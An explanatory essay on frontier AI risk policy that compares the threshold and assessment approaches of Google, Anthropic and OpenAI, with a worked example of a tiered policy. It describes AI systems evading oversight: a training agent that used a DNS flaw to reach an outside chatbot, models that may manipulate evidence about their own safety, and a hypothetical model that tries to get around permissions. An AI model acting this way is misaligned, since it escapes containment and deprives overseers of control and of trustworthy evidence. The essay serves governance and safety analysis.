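A policy can use narrow triggers to bring in safeguards early, then use a wider assessment to decide whether those safeguards are enough. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all do this now in different ways. The combination works best when assessors can add safeguards freely but need strong, published evidence to remove any that a trigger required. None of the three companies has fully adopted that rule, so a lot depends on who carries out the assessment and who can check it.

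### Google's early levels

In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework, below its existing Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated for the change, presents the new levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

There are two tracked levels so far. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm". The critical level for these weapons concerns the same attackers, but severe harm. A model reaches the tracked level for misalignment if it has situational awareness and can get around basic oversight. Cyberattack and manipulation have only critical levels.

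Google tests every new frontier model against these levels before its first release. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has become meaningfully more capable, using evidence such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. Google therefore uses a broad measure to help decide whether to test again, then uses narrow tests to determine whether the model has reached a tracked level. If it has, Google adds safeguards in proportion to the danger and assesses the remaining risk, which an internal governance body must accept before release. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case.

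Google also sets alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They differ from tracked levels, which mark smaller dangers that already exist. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

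Such a change is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy. But a company could make one with every new model, and outsiders would struggle to tell a better test from a lower standard. Google should publish each change and the reason for it.

Google's policy still depends almost entirely on named thresholds. Misalignment is a partial exception. Once a model crosses the tracked level, Google assesses it periodically, and also considers how the model tends to behave and how Google uses it internally. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

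### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models together, plus any internal model that adds significant risk beyond theirs. In each report, it explains how the models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and its safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. It also has to address any gap between its own protections and the ones it recommends for the whole industry.

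According to GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the company goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to existing risk. When a heavily redacted report needs outside review, the reviewer judges, among other things, whether the missing material changes the conclusions. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version, and they can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously.

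Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule, regardless of what its models can do. Named thresholds still determine which safeguards it plans and when outside review is required. Anthropic also assesses new models against these thresholds one by one, as it did with Mythos 5.2 in biology.

For misaligned AI, though, the obligation is mostly to report. When systems cross that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, but it gives no guarantee. Anthropic could keep to this plan even if the report showed that its protections were too weak.

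### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Before February 2026, each threshold in Anthropic's policy led to a numbered safety level with its own protections. Anthropic had defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event, with evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

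Models came close to Anthropic's capability thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure whether the models had crossed the thresholds, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. The standards for higher levels also began to look impossible for one company to meet. RAND describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have set easy standards for the levels it had not yet defined, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

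Version 3.0 therefore recommends that developers present a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but does not specify how they should do so.

GovAI was most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead publishes a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model, it won't get the same reaction. GovAI also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

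Some people lost trust in Anthropic because its old promise had seemed firmer than it was. An escape clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 proposals for capability thresholds, led the work on version 3.0. GovAI reports that he accepts that moving away from the implied promise to pause is the biggest change. But he stresses how much effort even the ASL-3 protections took, and thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI's own view became more positive, mainly because it prefers an honest, weaker policy to a promise that the company would probably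 not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better ones at similar cost.

This is a good defence of dropping a pause that Anthropic would have had to carry out alone. It doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced the pause with so little. GovAI suggests commitments that need no cooperation from competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain capability.

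The argument that lighter consequences make companies more honest is also weaker than it looks. They may make a company more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold, but they don't make an ambiguous measurement any clearer. Crossing the automated research threshold now has fairly minor consequences for Anthropic, yet the company still did not disclose how close it was.

"Strong argument" is also no more precise a standard than the thresholds it is meant to support. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. It would like third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but until somebody has that authority, Anthropic judges its own arguments.

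### OpenAI's controls by stage

OpenAI's newest controls depend mainly on where a model is and what it can reach. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the three stages that OpenAI set out in November. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What comes first | Main protections |
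|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Structured safety documentation, which OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
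| Release | Customers and their systems | More tests, a public safety report and, for the most capable models, outside testing | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it tries to keep the model contained. Staff can't do much real work with a contained model, so its behaviour matters more once they start using it. Research can also involve larger operations than most customers would run, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematics problem.

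These controls have a large advantage over capability thresholds because a developer can contain a model without first knowing how dangerous it is. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise used a flaw in the setup of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

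Since then, OpenAI has built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have helped little in September if staff spent most of the delay deciding what to do. OpenAI also now stops the work automatically if its monitors find that a model has reached the internet, which is a more useful change.

Thresholds still matter at each stage. The filters for internal use target cyberattacks and biological weapons because OpenAI has already decided that these abilities are dangerous. Each stage sets a minimum level of protection and capability ratings add to it, so OpenAI still requires extra safeguards during development for a model rated Critical, as Astra was.

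A research model could get second-stage access without the review if an engineer connected it to the company's messages "just for a test". Defining each stage by what the model can access would be safer, because new access would then count as a move to the next stage even if the engineer called it a test.

### Safety cases

Safety cases are still new to frontier AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them "nascent". Safety cases normally support decisions to deploy a system, but OpenAI wants to use them for training as well. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

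A simple safety case for a training run might make three claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff would stop it before it caused harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. The September incident disproved the first claim and supported the second. It raised doubts about the third, since two and a half hours would be far too long if the model were attacking another company. An overall verdict of "low risk" would not have shown OpenAI which safeguard to fix.

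The claims also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose each of the three protections fails in 10% of escape attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 0.1% of attempts. But if the model gains control of an administrator's account in 2% of attempts, and this defeats every protection, all three fail together at least 2% of the time, or at least 20 times as often. Reviewers should therefore look for a single failure that would undermine several parts of the argument.

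Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, models may do much of the work behind risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence about its own safety.

### What discretion costs

A wide assessment can catch dangers that no threshold covers, such as a model that often ignores its instructions, an engineer who grants too much access, or safeguards that staff forgot to switch on. It can also prevent some false alarms, for example by letting a model that is skilled at hacking help a few vetted defenders.

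The drawback of a wider assessment is that almost anything can become a reason to go ahead. A strong sales forecast, for example, can influence a judgment about whether benefits outweigh risks, even though it can't reduce a model's cyber rating.

Publishing its reasons constrains a company if it states in advance what would change its mind. A long report offers little protection if the company could have reached the same conclusion from much worse results. The company should name the test results or incidents that would lead it to delay a release, and explain any decision that departs from those criteria.

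Outside reviewers can help more if they have enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the subjects they would assess, which include misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. But he pointed out that this was much less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers made the same complaint.

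Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because so many of OpenAI's new controls apply before release.

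The reviewers do have some useful rights. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, will list which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement. When a reviewer reports no problems, readers can then at least tell whether it was allowed to look for them.

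The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. These requests show that the committee's role is more than ceremonial, though they don't prove that it is strict enough.

The most important protection is a default for when the evidence is unclear. Without one, a company that can't decide whether a model is safe can release it while the discussion continues. If the default is to keep the safeguards on and the model at its current stage, the people who want to move faster have to produce the evidence. The default should be strictest for the safeguards that are easiest to apply.

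### A tiered policy for a new coding model

Suppose a company trains a model that completes half of a set of programming tasks that would each take a skilled person a day. The company's policy has four steps.

| Step | Who decides | What would reverse the decision | How the company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high coding score leads to deeper tests | Nobody, because the rule is automatic | Much worse scores on new tasks, which would suggest that the model had memorised the old ones | Test an early version, or give the model poor tools |
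| A cyber finding leads to cyber safeguards | An internal safety group, using a published cut-off | A pass on a better test with a known, low miss rate | Treat a refusal as proof that the model lacks the skill |
| Cyber and autonomy together restrict internal use | The head of security | Failure on long tasks, even with the best available tools | Test single copies of a model that staff run in teams |
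| A full assessment decides on release | A board committee, after hearing from outside reviewers | New evidence about the safeguards or the model's behaviour | Fix the launch date first and write the argument to fit it |

The coding score is easy to obtain but is weak evidence of danger, so it triggers only tests of hacking, AI research and autonomy, along with basic monitoring of the company's own coding agents. The company has to switch off the model's refusals for the hacking tests, so it runs them in an isolated environment. It also repeats the coding test after each major round of training and whenever engineers build better tools, which makes it harder to rely on a low score from an early version.

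The tests and expert opinions suggest a 15% chance that the model has crossed the cyber threshold and less than a 1% chance that it could automate AI research. The company uses a 2% cut-off for filters and monitoring, so it filters cyber requests, vets customers who want advanced security help and strengthens protection of the weights. It adds no restrictions on AI research. Managers can add to the cyber safeguards but can't waive them.

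The company could remove those safeguards if it found better evidence. For example, if the model passed a test that misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall from 15% to about 1%. An outside laboratory should run that test with questions the company has never seen, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer.

The autonomy results are unclear. The model sometimes works for 12 hours without help and sometimes gets lost after two, so the company treats the condition as met. The cyber safeguards didn't depend on this result and were already in place. Staff can still program with the model, but it loses its passwords for the training systems, and monitoring must be able to block risky actions. The head of security makes this decision because the research team would lose the most time from these restrictions.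 She also has the company test groups of agents working together, since that is how the researchers use them.

In six weeks of internal use, the monitors record three attempts to get around permissions in 60,000 tasks. Such attempts are rare and no threshold covers them, but the full assessment can combine them with the hacking result. A model that is good at hacking and occasionally ignores its limits is more worrying than either finding alone would suggest. Outside testers find no serious way past the cyber filters.

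The board committee decides to release the model with the filters on, but holds back a version that can work unattended for days. It publishes its reasons and says it will reconsider after another 200,000 internal tasks if the monitors find no further attempts. If the outside testers had been unable to tell whether the filters worked, the model would have stayed in internal use, even if a competitor had just released something similar. If someone breaks the filters after release, the company must switch off the advanced cyber functions at once, without waiting for the committee to meet.
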